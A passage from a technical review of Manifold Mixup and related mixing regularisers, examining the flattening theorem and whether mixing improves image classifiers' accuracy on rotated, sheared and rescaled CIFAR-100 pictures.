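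| 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.83% |
| Manifold Mixup, gradient blocked below the mixing layer | 4.33% |
| Input Mixup | 3.82% |
| Manifold Mixup | 2.95% |

The blocked version was better than ordinary training but worse than either mixing method, so most of the gain depends on changing the lower layers. Part of the difference may be due to less training, because the blocked network's lower layers were updated only on batches that happened to be mixed at a lower point. This network also had the highest training loss of all the mixing variants.

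### The flattening theorem

The layers below the blend matter because they can move examples so that blended labels don't conflict with real ones. In a layer with a single activation, for example, two red examples might lie at 0 and 1, and a blue example at 2. An even blend of the red example at 0 and the blue one at 2 lies at 1 and is labelled half red and half blue, but the example already at 1 is fully red. The upper layers can give only one output for the value 1, so they can't fit both labels. If the lower layers move the second red example from 1 to 0, the conflict disappears. Input Mixup can't remove conflicts this way, because it blends fixed pixels and has no layers below the blend to move them.

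Verma and colleagues formalise this as a theorem. They assume that the lower layers can compute any function from images to activations, and the upper layers any function from activations to outputs. If the number of activations in the mixing layer, *D*, is at least *d* − 1, where *d* is the number of classes, the lowest possible Manifold Mixup loss on the training set is zero, and a linear upper network reaches it.

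The proof constructs such a network. It places all training examples of class *c* at one point *h*(*c*) and chooses the points so that a linear map

*f**(*h*) = *A*ᵀ*h* + *b*

sends each point to the label of its class. This takes *d* − 1 dimensions, because the labels of two classes are the ends of a line, those of three classes are the corners of a triangle, and so on. A linear map of this kind preserves averages:

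*f**(λ*h*(*c*) + (1 − λ)*h*(*e*)) = λ*y*(*c*) + (1 − λ)*y*(*e*).

The right-hand side is exactly the blended label, so the loss is zero for every pair of examples and every λ.

If the layer has more than *d* − 1 activations, the activations can change in *D* − *d* + 1 directions without changing the output of the linear map. The examples of a class can spread out along those directions without increasing the loss, but they have to coincide in the other *d* − 1. With two classes and three activations, for example, each class can spread over a plane, and the two planes are parallel. Verma and colleagues call this flattening.

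CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the theorem predicts flattening in 99 directions. The first block of a standard 18-layer network for CIFAR outputs 64 maps of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 activations, which leaves 65,437 directions free. This count is evidence against their further claim that in a wider layer most directions will be empty for each class.

The theorem also doesn't prove that Manifold Mixup causes flattening. It shows that one flat arrangement achieves zero loss, but it doesn't rule out other arrangements that do the same. In a layer with three or more activations, straight lines between randomly placed points almost never cross, so exact conflicts like the one at the value 1 are very rare. An upper network that can compute any function could then match all the blended labels without any flattening. A real network can't change its output arbitrarily fast between two lines that nearly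 cross, so there should still be some pressure to flatten, but its strength has to be measured.

The theorem also requires a loss, such as squared error, that is zero whenever the output equals the label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition, as the minimum of 0.61 in the example above shows, and it is computed from probabilities that are not a linear function of the activations.

The choice of loss changes what mixing does. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, work out the case of a linear predictor trained with squared error. Its error on a blend is the same blend of its errors on the two examples. Averaging the squares over all pairs gives

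mixed loss = (1 − 2*c*) × ordinary loss + 2*c* × (mean error)²,

where *c* is the average of λ(1 − λ). At the best linear fit the mean error is already zero, so mixing leaves the best fit exactly where it was. With squared error, then, blends affect the upper layers only as long as those layers are not linear. Hanselle and colleagues also construct examples in which mixing does change the best fit, one with cross-entropy and one with a predictor that squares its input. The theorem's linear picture is therefore an approximation for an ordinary classifier, and how good an approximation is again a matter for measurement.

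### Do real networks flatten?

Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with several regularisers, mixing at one fixed hidden layer when the method required it, then computed the singular values of each class's activations. Each singular value measures how far the activations extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from the longest extent to the shortest. If a class is flat, all but a few of its singular values are small.

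| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of all the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.73 | 78.67 | 1.52 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 | 2.17 |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 | 2.69 |
| Input Mixup | 33.46 | 66.89 | 2.00 |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 1.29 |

Manifold Mixup nearly halved the sum of the smaller values, while Input Mixup lowered it by 15%. Some of Manifold Mixup's reduction is overall shrinking, since it also lowered the largest value by 39%. The ratio in the last column removes the effect of scale. By that measure, only Manifold Mixup made the classes flatter than ordinary training did, and the change was modest, from 1.52 to 1.29.

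The result was more striking in a second experiment, where the networks had a narrow layer of 12 units after three wide ones and Manifold Mixup mixed examples only at that layer. With ten classes and 12 units, the theorem leaves each class three directions in which to vary. Manifold Mixup made most of the singular values within each class much smaller, while Input Mixup had no consistent effect. When Verma and colleagues analysed all classes together, the methods did not differ clearly, so the flattening took place within classes, as the theorem predicts. The flattening was weaker when a narrow layer of 30 units came after only one hidden layer, where the network has hardly begun to separate the classes.

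These networks are very different from the ones that matter here. They have no convolutional layers, MNIST is an easy task, and a layer of 12 units is far smaller than one with 65,536. Verma and colleagues did not publish the same measurements for the residual networks they later tested on deformed pictures. They did test the features of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 by giving each test picture the class of its nearest neighbours among the features. The error was 6.09% after ordinary training, 5.54% after Input Mixup and 5.16% after Manifold Mixup, so the classes are somewhat better separated on upright photographs as well.

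Work on Input Mixup supports the linear picture only in part. In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined the last-layer activations of networks trained on blends. With squared error, a blend's activations were averages of the positions of its two classes, much as in the theorem. With cross-entropy, blends of two classes formed bands along the boundary between them. Blends of two pictures from the same class gathered at one place whatever the value of λ. But classes also gather this way after long ordinary training, as Papyan and others found in 2020, so compact classes in the last layer can't by themselves explain an advantage of mixing.

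Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues (2022), in *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?*, measured each layer's linearity by blending pairs of test pictures and comparing the layer's activations for the blended picture with the blend of its activations for the two originals. After training with Input Mixup on a small part of CIFAR-10, the first and last layers were more linear than after ordinary training, but the layers in between were less linear. They infer that a network makes up for linearity imposed in some layers by becoming less linear in others, unless training regularises all of them.

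This is a decent argument for mixing at several depths. It conflicts somewhat with a finding of Fisher and colleagues, who traced a few blends through a transformer and concluded that Input Mixup already produces effects like those of Manifold Mixup in earlier layers. Chaudhry and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence because they average over many pairs and five training runs, although they come from a single kind of convolutional network.

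### Where a rotated picture lands

Even perfect flattening would not guarantee anything about rotated pictures. The theorem concerns only the training points and allows the lower layers to compute any function, so they could map every training picture to the right point in the hidden layer and every rotated one to a different point. A network with zero loss could therefore classify all rotated pictures correctly, or none of them.

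Suppose a layer has two activations, and the linear map after it uses only the first, which is 0 for ships and 1 for dogs. Rotating an upright ship at (0, 3) might move it to (0, 5), which leaves the predicted class unchanged, or to (0.6, 3), which the model classifies as a dog. The outcome depends on how the filters in earlier layers respond to the rotated picture, and no blend of upright pictures trains them on rotated ones.

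Verma and colleagues give three reasons for wanting flat classes. The first is that flat classes take up little volume, so a random point between them is likely to get a low-confidence prediction. This helps with knowing when not to trust the network, but accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, not on how high that probability is. The other two reasons are a theoretical and an experimental link between compressed representations and good performance on new data, but both links concern new images of the same kind as those used in training.

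A better argument is that mixing pushes classes apart. Verma and colleagues plotted the activations of networks with a two-unit layer and found that Manifold Mixup produced tighter classes with wider gaps between them. If a rotation moves the activations by a given amount, a wider gap means fewer pictures cross into another class. This could help with small rotations, as long as mixing doesn't also make a rotation move the activations further. To test this, one could measure how far a 20-degree rotation moves a picture's activations, relative to the gap between classes, with and without mixing. Verma and colleagues report accuracies on deformed pictures but not this measurement.

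### The digit experiment

Verma and colleagues use the computer-drawn pictures described earlier to illustrate what mixing would need in order to teach a network about new angles. The label is either the digit or the direction of its lean. A program draws each picture from a few numbers, called factors, one of which is the angle. All training pictures had angles between −70 and −50 degrees or between 50 and 80 degrees, so the range around upright was missing.

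They compared ordinary training and Input Mixup with an idealised method that takes a weighted average of two examples' factors, such as rotation angle, and draws a new picture from the result. Given one digit at −60 degrees and another at 60, Input Mixup with λ = 0.7 overlays the two images, with the second digit fainter. Factor mixing draws a single digit at 0.7 × (−60) + 0.3 × 60 = −24 degrees.

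| Task | Test angles | No mixing | Input Mixup | Factor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | −30 to 30 | 63.05% | 66.09% | 99.06% |
| Left or right lean | −30 to −10 or 10 to 30 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 94.77% |
| Lean, with the boundary moved | −30 to −20 or −10 to 30 | 21.25% | 18.40% | 84.02% |

Telling a 1 from a 7 is the task closest to classifying rotated photographs, because the angle doesn't affect the label. Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary network had learned little that carried over to the new angles. Input Mixup raised accuracy by three percentage points but still got a third of the pictures wrong. Its predictions were much better calibrated, with an average loss of 1.42 instead of 4.29.

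Factor mixing almost solved the task because it put pictures at the missing angles into the training set. This made the method a form of data augmentation with rotations, so the test angles were no longer unseen in the sense used here.

For Manifold Mixup to do the same, some hidden layer would need to represent angle so that the average of two activations matches the activations of a picture at the angle in between, and the training pictures would need to include angles on both sides of those in the test. Most photograph collections don't meet the second condition, because nearly all their pictures are close to upright. The average of two angles near zero is near zero, so even if a hidden layer met the first condition, mixing would never yield a 40-degree rotation. Object size is more promising, since photographs show objects at many distances.

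Verma and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not a fair test of Manifold Mixup, and make no claim about when networks learn layers of this kind.

### Mixing as a limit on slopes

A different account treats mixing as a penalty on how steeply the output changes. Write *a* = 1 − λ for the share of the second picture. The blend is then

*x* + *a*(*x*′ − *x*),

which is a step from *x* towards *x*′. For a short step, the change in the output is roughly *a* times the slope of the network in that direction, which mathematicians call a directional derivative.

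Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*, expand the Input Mixup loss in this way. They show that it equals the ordinary loss plus a series of terms that involve directional derivatives of every order. For a single picture, the first of these terms is

E[*a*] × (*p*(*x*) − *y*)ᵀ *J*(*x*) (*x̄* − *x*).

*p*(*x*) holds the predicted probabilities, *J*(*x*) is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every pixel, and *x̄* is the average training picture. The factor E[*a*], the average share of the second picture, is α/(2α + 1), which is 0.14 for α = 0.2, 1/3 for α = 1 and 0.4 for α = 2. Zou and colleagues argue that the first term dominates because *a* is small. But *a* isn't very small at α = 1 or 2, so the later terms probably matter too.

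The first term does not always act as a penalty. It multiplies the slopes by the prediction error and by a number that depends on the angle between the slope and the direction towards *x̄*. When this product is negative, training makes the slope steeper. Zou and colleagues found negative values for some CIFAR-10 pictures early in training, in networks with 18 and 50 layers, and designed their method, MixupE, to avoid them.

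A slight rotation changes a picture in a particular direction in the space of its 3,072 pixel values, and a network tolerates the rotation if its slope in that direction is small. Mixing limits the slopes in directions that lead towards other training pictures, and these directions may have little in common with that of a rotation. The difference between two unrelated photographs consists mostly of broad areas of light and colour, while a slight rotation mainly changes pixels along edges.

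Manifold Mixup applies the same kind of limit to differences between hidden-layer activations. These differences may well reflect changes of pose or size, which would make the limit more relevant to deformations. But blending two images trains the output to stay constant along the line between them only if they share a class, and on CIFAR-100 only one random pair in a hundred does. Blending images from different classes trains the output to change at a steady rate along that line.

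Tests with tiny pixel changes designed to fool the classifier also suggest that mixing protects in some directions and not in others. Verma and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 accuracy after a simple single-step attack and found 36.3% with ordinary training, 71.5% with Input Mixup and 77.5% with Manifold Mixup. Manifold Mixup brought no significant improvement against stronger multi-step attacks. They had expected this limit, because mixing covers only the directions between examples.

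### Which features mixing favours

Recent theory asks which features of a picture a network learns when it trains on blends. Li and colleagues analyse a small convolutional network in which each class has two recognisable features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft. Blending makes the class's own features fainter by an amount *C*₂ and strengthens the features of other classes by *C*₃. To lower its loss, the network has to respond more strongly to the right features, by a factor of at least

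0.6 / (0.6 − *C*₂ − *C*₃).

If both amounts are 0.15, the responses are at least twice as strong as after ordinary training. The theorem predicts the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures and higher accuracy on noisier ones. The first prediction does not match the paper's own experiments, where Input Mixup raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a 16-layer network from 63.7% to 67.4%. Random cropping alone reached 69.3%, and cropping combined with mixing reached 71.4%.

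Their theory does not cover rotated or rescaled features. In their model, a picture is a set of patches, and the network adds up its responses to all of them, so moving a feature from one patch to another does not change the output. A rotated nose would be a different feature. One could extend the argument to slight rotations. These weaken the original response without removing it, so a network with stronger responses might still recognise the object. That gives some reason to expect gains at 10 or 20 degrees, but no reason to expect them at 80.

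Nor does mixing contain anything that specifically discourages features that change with viewing conditions. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026)

 compares training methods in a simplified model with several environments, meaning sets of examples collected under different conditions. In the calculation of *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, blending examples from two environments only changes two averages in the ordinary loss, that of the input times the label and that of the squared input. A method called DANN, by contrast, adds a separate term that penalises features from which one could predict the environment. A training set of upright photographs has only one environment as far as rotation is concerned, so it would give even DANN nothing to work with.

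Mixing may even favour features that separate the classes less well. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove that a linear classifier trained with Input Mixup relies almost entirely on the features that vary least within each class, even when a more variable feature separates the classes better. Ordinary training with weight decay gives the better feature at least half of the squared weight.

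They tested this on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10 by setting one colour value of the top left pixel in each training picture to a small positive or negative number, depending on the class. The test pictures lacked this mark. Classifiers trained with Input Mixup had high test errors at every α tested, up to 8, because they had learned little except the marked pixel. Classifiers trained with weight decay made far fewer errors. The result was similar for a small neural network on MNIST digits with faint background colours that matched the class in training but not in the test.

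The proof about features covers only linear models, and Chidambaram and Ge added the misleading marks themselves. Still, the tendency they describe resembles flattening, which also removes variation within a class. In a collection of upright photographs, an object's orientation is among the features that vary least. For example, the waterline under a ship is nearly always horizontal. If mixing makes a network rely more on such features, it could lower accuracy on rotated pictures, which would counteract any benefit from wider gaps between classes.

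## What Manifold Mixup changed at each strength of deformation

There are only weak theoretical reasons to expect that blending upright pictures helps with turned or resized ones, so the case for Manifold Mixup depends on measurements. The most detailed measurements come from Verma and colleagues themselves, who tested four training methods on the 17 deformed CIFAR-100 test sets described earlier. Manifold Mixup scored 5 to 9 points higher than ordinary training on every rotated and sheared set, and up to 26 points higher on shrunken pictures. It scored lower than ordinary training on strongly enlarged pictures.

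### The experiment

Each network was a PreActResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network in which shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. It trained on the ordinary CIFAR-100 training set for 1,200 epochs, or passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Weight decay was 0.0001, and the step size fell tenfold at set points.

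The four methods were ordinary training, Input Mixup with α = 1, Input Mixup with α = 2, and Manifold Mixup with α = 2. Running Input Mixup with both values of α allows a comparison with Manifold Mixup at equal α and gives the older method two chances to outperform it.

The next table gives the accuracy on undeformed pictures and on the mildest two or three strengths of each deformation.

| Test set | No mixing | Input Mixup, α = 1 | Input Mixup, α = 2 | Manifold Mixup, α = 2 | Manifold Mixup minus no mixing |
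|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeformed | 76.45% | 79.47% | – | 81.65% | +5.2 |
| Rotation up to 20° | 52.96% | 55.55% | 56.48% | 60.08% | +7.1 |
| Rotation up to 40° | 33.82% | 37.73% | 36.78% | 42.13% | +8.3 |
| Rotation up to 60° | 26.77% | 28.47% | 27.53% | 33.78% | +7.0 |
| Shear up to 28.6° | 55.92% | 58.16% | 60.01% | 62.85% | +6.9 |
| Shear up to 57.3° | 35.66% | 39.34% | 39.70% | 44.27% | +8.6 |
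| Zoom-in 80% | 47.95% | 52.18% | 50.47% | 52.70% | +4.8 |
| Zoom-in 60% | 12.68% | 13.75% | 13.12% | 11.49% | −1.2 |
| Zoom-out 120% | 43.18% | 60.02% | 61.62% | 63.59% | +20.4 |
| Zoom-out 140% | 19.34% | 41.81% | 42.02% | 45.29% | +26.0 |
| Zoom-out 160% | 11.12% | 25.48% | 25.85% | 27.02% | +15.9 |

The other seven sets have the most extreme deformations. Manifold Mixup gained 5.8 points over ordinary training on rotations of up to 80 degrees and at least 5 points on each of the three widest shear sets. It scored below ordinary training on the 40% and 20% zoom-ins, where every method scored very low. Input Mixup scored higher than Manifold Mixup on the 180% zoom-out.

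### Rotation and shear

Each rotation range includes the smaller ones, so the similar gains of 7.1, 8.3, 7.0 and 5.8 points may hide differences between angles. The next table therefore uses the band formula given earlier to score each band of angles separately.

| Rotation, in either direction | No mixing | Input Mixup, α = 1 | Input Mixup, α = 2 | Manifold Mixup | Manifold Mixup minus no mixing |
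|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20° | 53.0% | 55.6% | 56.5% | 60.1% | +7.1 |
| 20 to 40° | 14.7% | 19.9% | 17.1% | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| 40 to 60° | 12.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 17.1% | +4.4 |

Between 60 and 80 degrees the gain shrinks to about 2 points. The outer bands are imprecise because any error in the accuracy for 60 degrees is tripled in the last row, and any error in the accuracy for 80 degrees is quadrupled. The apparent harm from Input Mixup between 40 and 60 degrees could therefore be chance. Still, the benefit seems to be concentrated below 40 degrees, which fits the earlier argument that a network can't learn about large rotations from blends of nearly upright pictures.

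Manifold Mixup's largest gain was between 20 and 40 degrees, where it raised accuracy by almost two thirds, but the network still misclassified three out of four pictures.

Input Mixup gave about half of Manifold Mixup's gain on rotations of up to 20 and 40 degrees, and a quarter of it on rotations of up to 60 degrees. So on rotated pictures, mixing in the hidden layers adds a benefit that mixing pixels does not.

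Shear follows the same pattern. For shears between 28.6 and 57.3 degrees, Manifold Mixup raised accuracy from 15.4% without mixing to 25.7%. Accuracy rises again at the widest range, where many of the shears are mild, as explained earlier, so a gain there comes partly from barely deformed images.

### Zoom-out

Classifiers with ordinary training did surprisingly badly on shrunken images. The 120% zoom-out crops nothing and makes the object only a sixth narrower, but it reduced accuracy from 76% to 43%, a larger drop than rotations of up to 20 degrees caused.

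Mixing recovered much of this loss, and Input Mixup alone achieved nearly all of the recovery. Input Mixup gained 17 to 18 points at 120%, 22 to 23 at 140% and 14 to 15 at 160%, compared with 20, 26 and 16 for Manifold Mixup. Manifold Mixup led the better Input Mixup network by 2.0, 3.3 and 1.2 points at these strengths and fell behind at 180%. It would therefore be misleading to quote the 26-point gain as evidence for hidden-layer interpolation. Part of Manifold Mixup's gain may also come from blended pixels, because the input is normally one of the layers it mixes.

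Verma and colleagues do not explain why blending pixels helps so much here. One guess starts from a result of Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*. They prove that Input Mixup's loss equals the ordinary loss on altered examples. The method first moves each picture towards the average training picture,

*x̃* = *x̄* + θ̄(*x* − *x̄*),

and moves its label towards the average label in the same way. It then adds a random disturbance that averages to zero and includes a faint copy of another picture. Here θ̄ is the average weight of the dominant picture in a blend, 0.75 for α = 1 and 0.69 for α = 2. The network thus learns to name objects that have lost a quarter or more of their contrast and compete with unrelated content.

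A shrunken object on a black frame poses a similar problem. When the original picture fills only half of the frame, the black part changes the averages the network takes over all positions. A network trained on faint objects might classify such images better.

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, measured a related effect on ImageNet. They took a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and gave it the same pictures at 64 by 64. The share of zeros among the averaged activations rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, so the final layer received values outside the range it had been trained on, and accuracy fell from 77.0% to 29.4%. Their small pictures had no black frame, and they did not test mixing, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Scoring the four CIFAR-100 networks on the border-only control described earlier would test it with little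 computation.

### Robustness or general accuracy

Manifold Mixup also raised accuracy on clean images, from 76.45% to 81.65%. A classifier that does better on clean images would usually do better on deformed ones too, so some of the gain on deformed images may come from this general improvement.

The simpler one is retention. The other follows effective robustness and estimates what an ordinary network with 81.65% clean accuracy would score. Verma and colleagues tested only one ordinary network, which is too few to fit the reference line properly. The table below uses the assumption from the earlier invented example that the odds of a correct answer on deformed pictures are a fixed multiple of the odds on clean ones. The multiple for each test set comes from the unmixed network's results.

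| Test set | Retention, no mixing | Retention, Input Mixup, α = 1 | Retention, Manifold Mixup | Accuracy expected at 81.65% clean accuracy | Manifold Mixup's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 69.3% | 69.9% | 73.6% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Rotation up to 40° | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.6% | 41.2% | 42.1% |
| Rotation up to 60° | 35.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Shear up to 28.6° | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.0% | 63.5% | 62.9% |
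| Shear up to 57.3° | 46.6% | 49.5% | 54.2% | 43.2% | 44.3% |
| Zoom-in 80% | 62.7% | 65.7% | 64.5% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| Zoom-in 60% | 16.6% | 17.3% | 14.1% | 16.6% | 11.5% |
| Zoom-out 120% | 56.5% | 75.5% | 77.9% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| Zoom-out 140% | 25.3% | 52.6% | 55.5% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| Zoom-out 160% | 14.5% | 32.1% | 33.1% | 14.6% | 27.0% |

Manifold Mixup's gains under rotation and shear are about what one would expect from any change that improved clean accuracy by the same amount. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, retention rose from about 69% to 74%, but under the fixed-odds assumption, an ordinary network that improved to 81.65% clean accuracy would also have a retention of about 74%. On all five rotation and shear sets in the table, Manifold Mixup's accuracy is within about a point of the figure expected under that assumption.

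On zoom-outs, by contrast, the network's accuracy was 12 to 21 points higher than expected, a gap far too large for the assumption to explain. On zoom-ins, it was 3 to 5 points lower than expected.

The fixed-odds rule is only an assumption, and real networks might follow a steeper or flatter line. Verma and colleagues also reported the same accuracies on deformed images, to the second decimal, in the first version of the paper in 2018 and the published version in 2019, although the clean accuracies changed. For the 34-layer network, clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.5% with Input Mixup and from 79.6% to 81.65% with Manifold Mixup. The accuracies on deformed images may therefore come from the earlier networks, in which case dividing them by the 2019 clean accuracies mixes two sets of runs.

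If Manifold Mixup's clean accuracy is 79.6%, its retention at 20 degrees becomes 75.5%. Its expected accuracy falls to 57.5% for rotations of up to 20 degrees and to 38.1% for those of up to 40 degrees. General accuracy would then explain about two thirds of the gain in the 20-degree test and half of the gain in the 40-degree test, leaving 3 to 4 points that could be real tolerance of rotation. We can't tell from the published numbers which calculation is right.

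This distinction matters to someone who already has a strong classifier and hopes that mixing will make it more tolerant of rotated images. It matters less to someone who only wants the most accurate network, because Manifold Mixup classified more rotated and sheared images correctly than any of the alternatives, without losing accuracy on undeformed images.

### Missing error bars and the word "consistently"

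Verma and colleagues give standard deviations over five runs for this network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (0.33 to 0.40 points), but none for the deformed sets. The nearest substitute is the spread between runs that Faramarzi and colleagues found, which was up to 1.0 point for rotation and shear and 2.7 points for rescaling. If each figure in the table came from a single network, chance differences between two methods would have a standard deviation of up to about 1.4 points for rotation and shear and 3.8 points for rescaling.

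By that standard, the gains over ordinary training are clear for rotated and sheared pictures, as are the large gains for zoomed-out ones. Manifold Mixup's lead over the better Input Mixup network is also reasonably certain for rotation and shear, at 2.8 to 5.3 points on the sets in the table. For rescaled pictures, that lead is at most 3.3 points and remains uncertain.

The differences between the two Input Mixup networks, which reach 1.9 points, also suggest how large the noise is. Neither network is consistently ahead. For example, α = 2 is better for rotations of up to 20 degrees and α = 1 for rotations of up to 40. Some of this may be a real effect of α, but an effect that changes direction between neighbouring sets is more likely to be chance.

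In the 2018 version, the caption to the deformation results says that Manifold Mixup "consistently allows the model to be more robust" to shearing, rescaling and rotation. The results on all seven test sets printed there support this. The main text of the 2019 version gives results on eight sets, and Manifold Mixup has the lowest accuracy of the four methods on one of them, the 60% zoom-in. It is also not the best on the 40% and 20% zoom-ins and the 180% zoom-out, which appear only in the appendix.

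"Consistently" is fair for rotation and shear, where Manifold Mixup came first on all nine sets. It is too strong for rescaling, where the method came first on four of eight sets. The nine wins are not independent confirmations, because they came from the same trained networks and the ranges of deformation overlap. New training runs are stronger evidence, and later work, including that of Zou and colleagues and *Catch-Up Mix* (2024), has reused the test with other networks or images.

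### What could explain the zoom-in failure

At the 80% zoom-in, Manifold Mixup gained 4.8 points over ordinary training, but Input Mixup with α = 1 gained 4.2 and had slightly higher retention. Manifold Mixup's advantage disappears below 80%. At 60%, it scored 1.2 points less than ordinary training and 2.3 points less than Input Mixup with α = 1. The 20% scores are close to guessing, so only the 60% and perhaps the 40% results need explaining.

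Chance could plausibly explain the apparent pattern of losses at 60%, 40% and 20%, because the same network produced all three and a single unlucky training run could account for them. The shortfall against the expected accuracy is larger (5 points at 60%), but it depends on the fixed-odds assumption, which is least reliable at such low accuracies.

If the effect is real, hidden-layer mixing is probably the cause, because both Input Mixup networks did slightly better than ordinary training at 60%. Input Mixup and Manifold Mixup both use blended labels and faded pictures, so neither of these can be the whole cause.

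One conjecture is that Manifold Mixup makes the network depend more on seeing the whole object at its usual size. Flattening removes variation within a class, including variation in the object's size in the frame. An enlarged crop shows a wheel or an ear instead of the whole car or cat, so its activations may land far from the compact region that the class occupies. A network trained without mixing, whose classes are more scattered, might have classified a few of these partial views correctly. By the same reasoning, however, Manifold Mixup should also do poorly on shrunken objects, but it did well on those until 180%.

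Blur is another possible explanation. An enlarged CIFAR crop is blurry and lacks the fine texture of the training images, so a training method that increased the network's reliance on fine texture would do worse on zoom-ins. The available evidence is mixed and concerns Input Mixup on ImageNet. According to *Robustmix* (2023), whose method aims to reduce this reliance, a ResNet-50 trained with Input Mixup lost more accuracy than one trained with Robustmix when a filter removed fine detail. But Input Mixup raised accuracy on pictures repainted in misleading textures from 15.6% to 20.1%, and slightly increased the share of decisions that followed an object's shape. That suggests less dependence on texture than after ordinary training, so blur is not a convincing explanation.

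Neither conjecture explains why all four methods collapse between 80% and 60%. Touvron and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A convolutional network has to learn about size from its training pictures, and the usual CIFAR recipe never enlarges an object. The usual ImageNet recipe uses random crops that enlarge objects, so on average they appear in the test pictures at only about 0.8 times their training size.

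That difference can reverse the effect of a mild enlargement. When Touvron and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 288 instead of 224 pixels, objects became 29% larger and accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.4%. The 80% zoom-in on CIFAR-100 makes objects 25% larger, and the unmixed network lost 28.5 points. The comparison isn't exact, since the CIFAR crop also discards 36% of the picture and adds no real detail, but it is a reason not to assume the zoom-in results apply to networks trained with random resized crops.

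Two more test sets would separate these explanations. One would crop the centre without enlarging it, which removes the surrounding content but keeps the object's size and sharpness. The other, the resampled control described earlier, adds the blur but keeps the framing. If Manifold Mixup fell behind only on the cropped set, the likely cause would be the loss of context. If it fell behind only on the resampled set, the likely cause would be the blur. If it fell behind on neither, and the deficit at 60% appeared again in several new training runs, the main candidate would be the change in object size.

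## Later mixing methods and repeat tests

The inventors of Manifold Mixup ran the original test on deformed CIFAR-100 images themselves, so the results needed repeating by others. The papers introducing three later mixing methods, PatchUp (2020), MixupE (2022) and Catch-up Mix (2024), included versions of the same test. The PatchUp and Catch-up Mix studies trained their own Manifold Mixup networks, while the MixupE study copied the old figures. The repeats are not fully independent, because Vikas Verma, the first author of the Manifold Mixup paper, also co-wrote the PatchUp and MixupE papers. All three studies used Manifold Mixup as a baseline to beat, so the researchers had no reason to tune it generously.

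### Cutout and CutMix

These tests also include two simpler methods for comparison. Cutout blanks out a square of each training picture and keeps the label, so the network must classify the object from what remains. CutMix fills the removed region with the same region of another training picture and splits the label between the two classes in proportion to area. If the first picture's share is λ, the sides of the pasted rectangle are √(1 − λ) times those of the picture. On a CIFAR picture with λ = 0.75, a 16 by 16 piece of a dog photograph replaces part of a ship photograph, and the label becomes 75% ship and 25% dog.

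CutMix avoids the overlaid images of Input Mixup because each pixel comes from a single photograph. But Faramarzi and colleagues point out that its label can be wrong, because the pasted rectangle may contain only background. The network would still be trained to answer "25% dog" for a patch of grass.

### PatchUp

PatchUp moves the cutting and pasting into the hidden layers. At each training step the program picks a random layer and runs two pictures as far as that layer. It then marks blocks of the first picture's feature maps, the grids of activations that the filters produce. In the version called Hard PatchUp, the second picture's activations replace the marked blocks. In Soft PatchUp, a weighted average of the two pictures' activations does. With *h* and *h*′ for the activations of the two pictures, and a mask *M* that is 0 inside the blocks and 1 elsewhere, the results are

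Hard: *M*⊙*h* + (1 − *M*)⊙*h*′,
Soft: *M*⊙*h* + (1 − *M*)⊙(λ*h* + (1 − λ)*h*′),

where ⊙ multiplies position by position.

The program places the blocks by choosing centres at random. A setting γ controls roughly what share of the map changes, and the program converts it into a probability for each centre:

γ × (area of the map) / (area of a block × number of positions where a block fits).

For a 32 by 32 map, 7 by 7 blocks and γ = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 1,024 / (49 × 676), or about 1.5%. That gives at least ten blocks on average, which may overlap to form irregular shapes.

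The first picture's share of the label depends on how many features are left unchanged. If 60% are unchanged, Hard PatchUp gives the first picture 60% of the label, and Soft PatchUp with λ = 0.7 gives it 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. When PatchUp randomly selects the input, it swaps a single rectangle, much as CutMix does.

Faramarzi and colleagues argue that swapping blocks of activations between two pictures gives the upper layers more varied examples. Manifold Mixup can only produce points on the straight line between the two pictures' activations, whereas swapping blocks produces points well away from that line.

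PatchUp's loss has two terms, one modelled on CutMix and one on Input Mixup. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms as published are equal, and the loss is twice the usual one. Faramarzi and colleagues used the same base settings for every method, so PatchUp's gradients were in effect twice as large. This may have contributed to its lead.

They trained five networks per method on CIFAR-100, using the same 34-layer architecture as Verma and colleagues, and averaged the results. The published table gives error rates, which the next table converts to accuracies. Puzzle Mix, which the revised paper added to the comparison, cuts and pastes like CutMix but searches for a mask that keeps the most informative parts of both pictures.

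| Test set | Cutout | CutMix | Manifold Mixup | Puzzle Mix | Soft PatchUp | Hard PatchUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeformed | 77.58% | 80.06% | 81.28% | 80.03% | 81.37% | 82.31% |
| Rotation up to 20° | 62.55% | 64.58% | 64.56% | 68.30% | 68.86% | 69.59% |
| Rotation up to 40° | 41.25% | 42.17% | 45.58% | 45.96% | 46.58% | 50.04% |
| Shear up to 28.6° | 63.45% | 65.85% | 65.85% | 68.37% | 71.02% | 70.43% |
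| Shear up to 57.3° | 42.26% | 46.36% | 44.56% | 47.51% | 50.90% | 49.68% |
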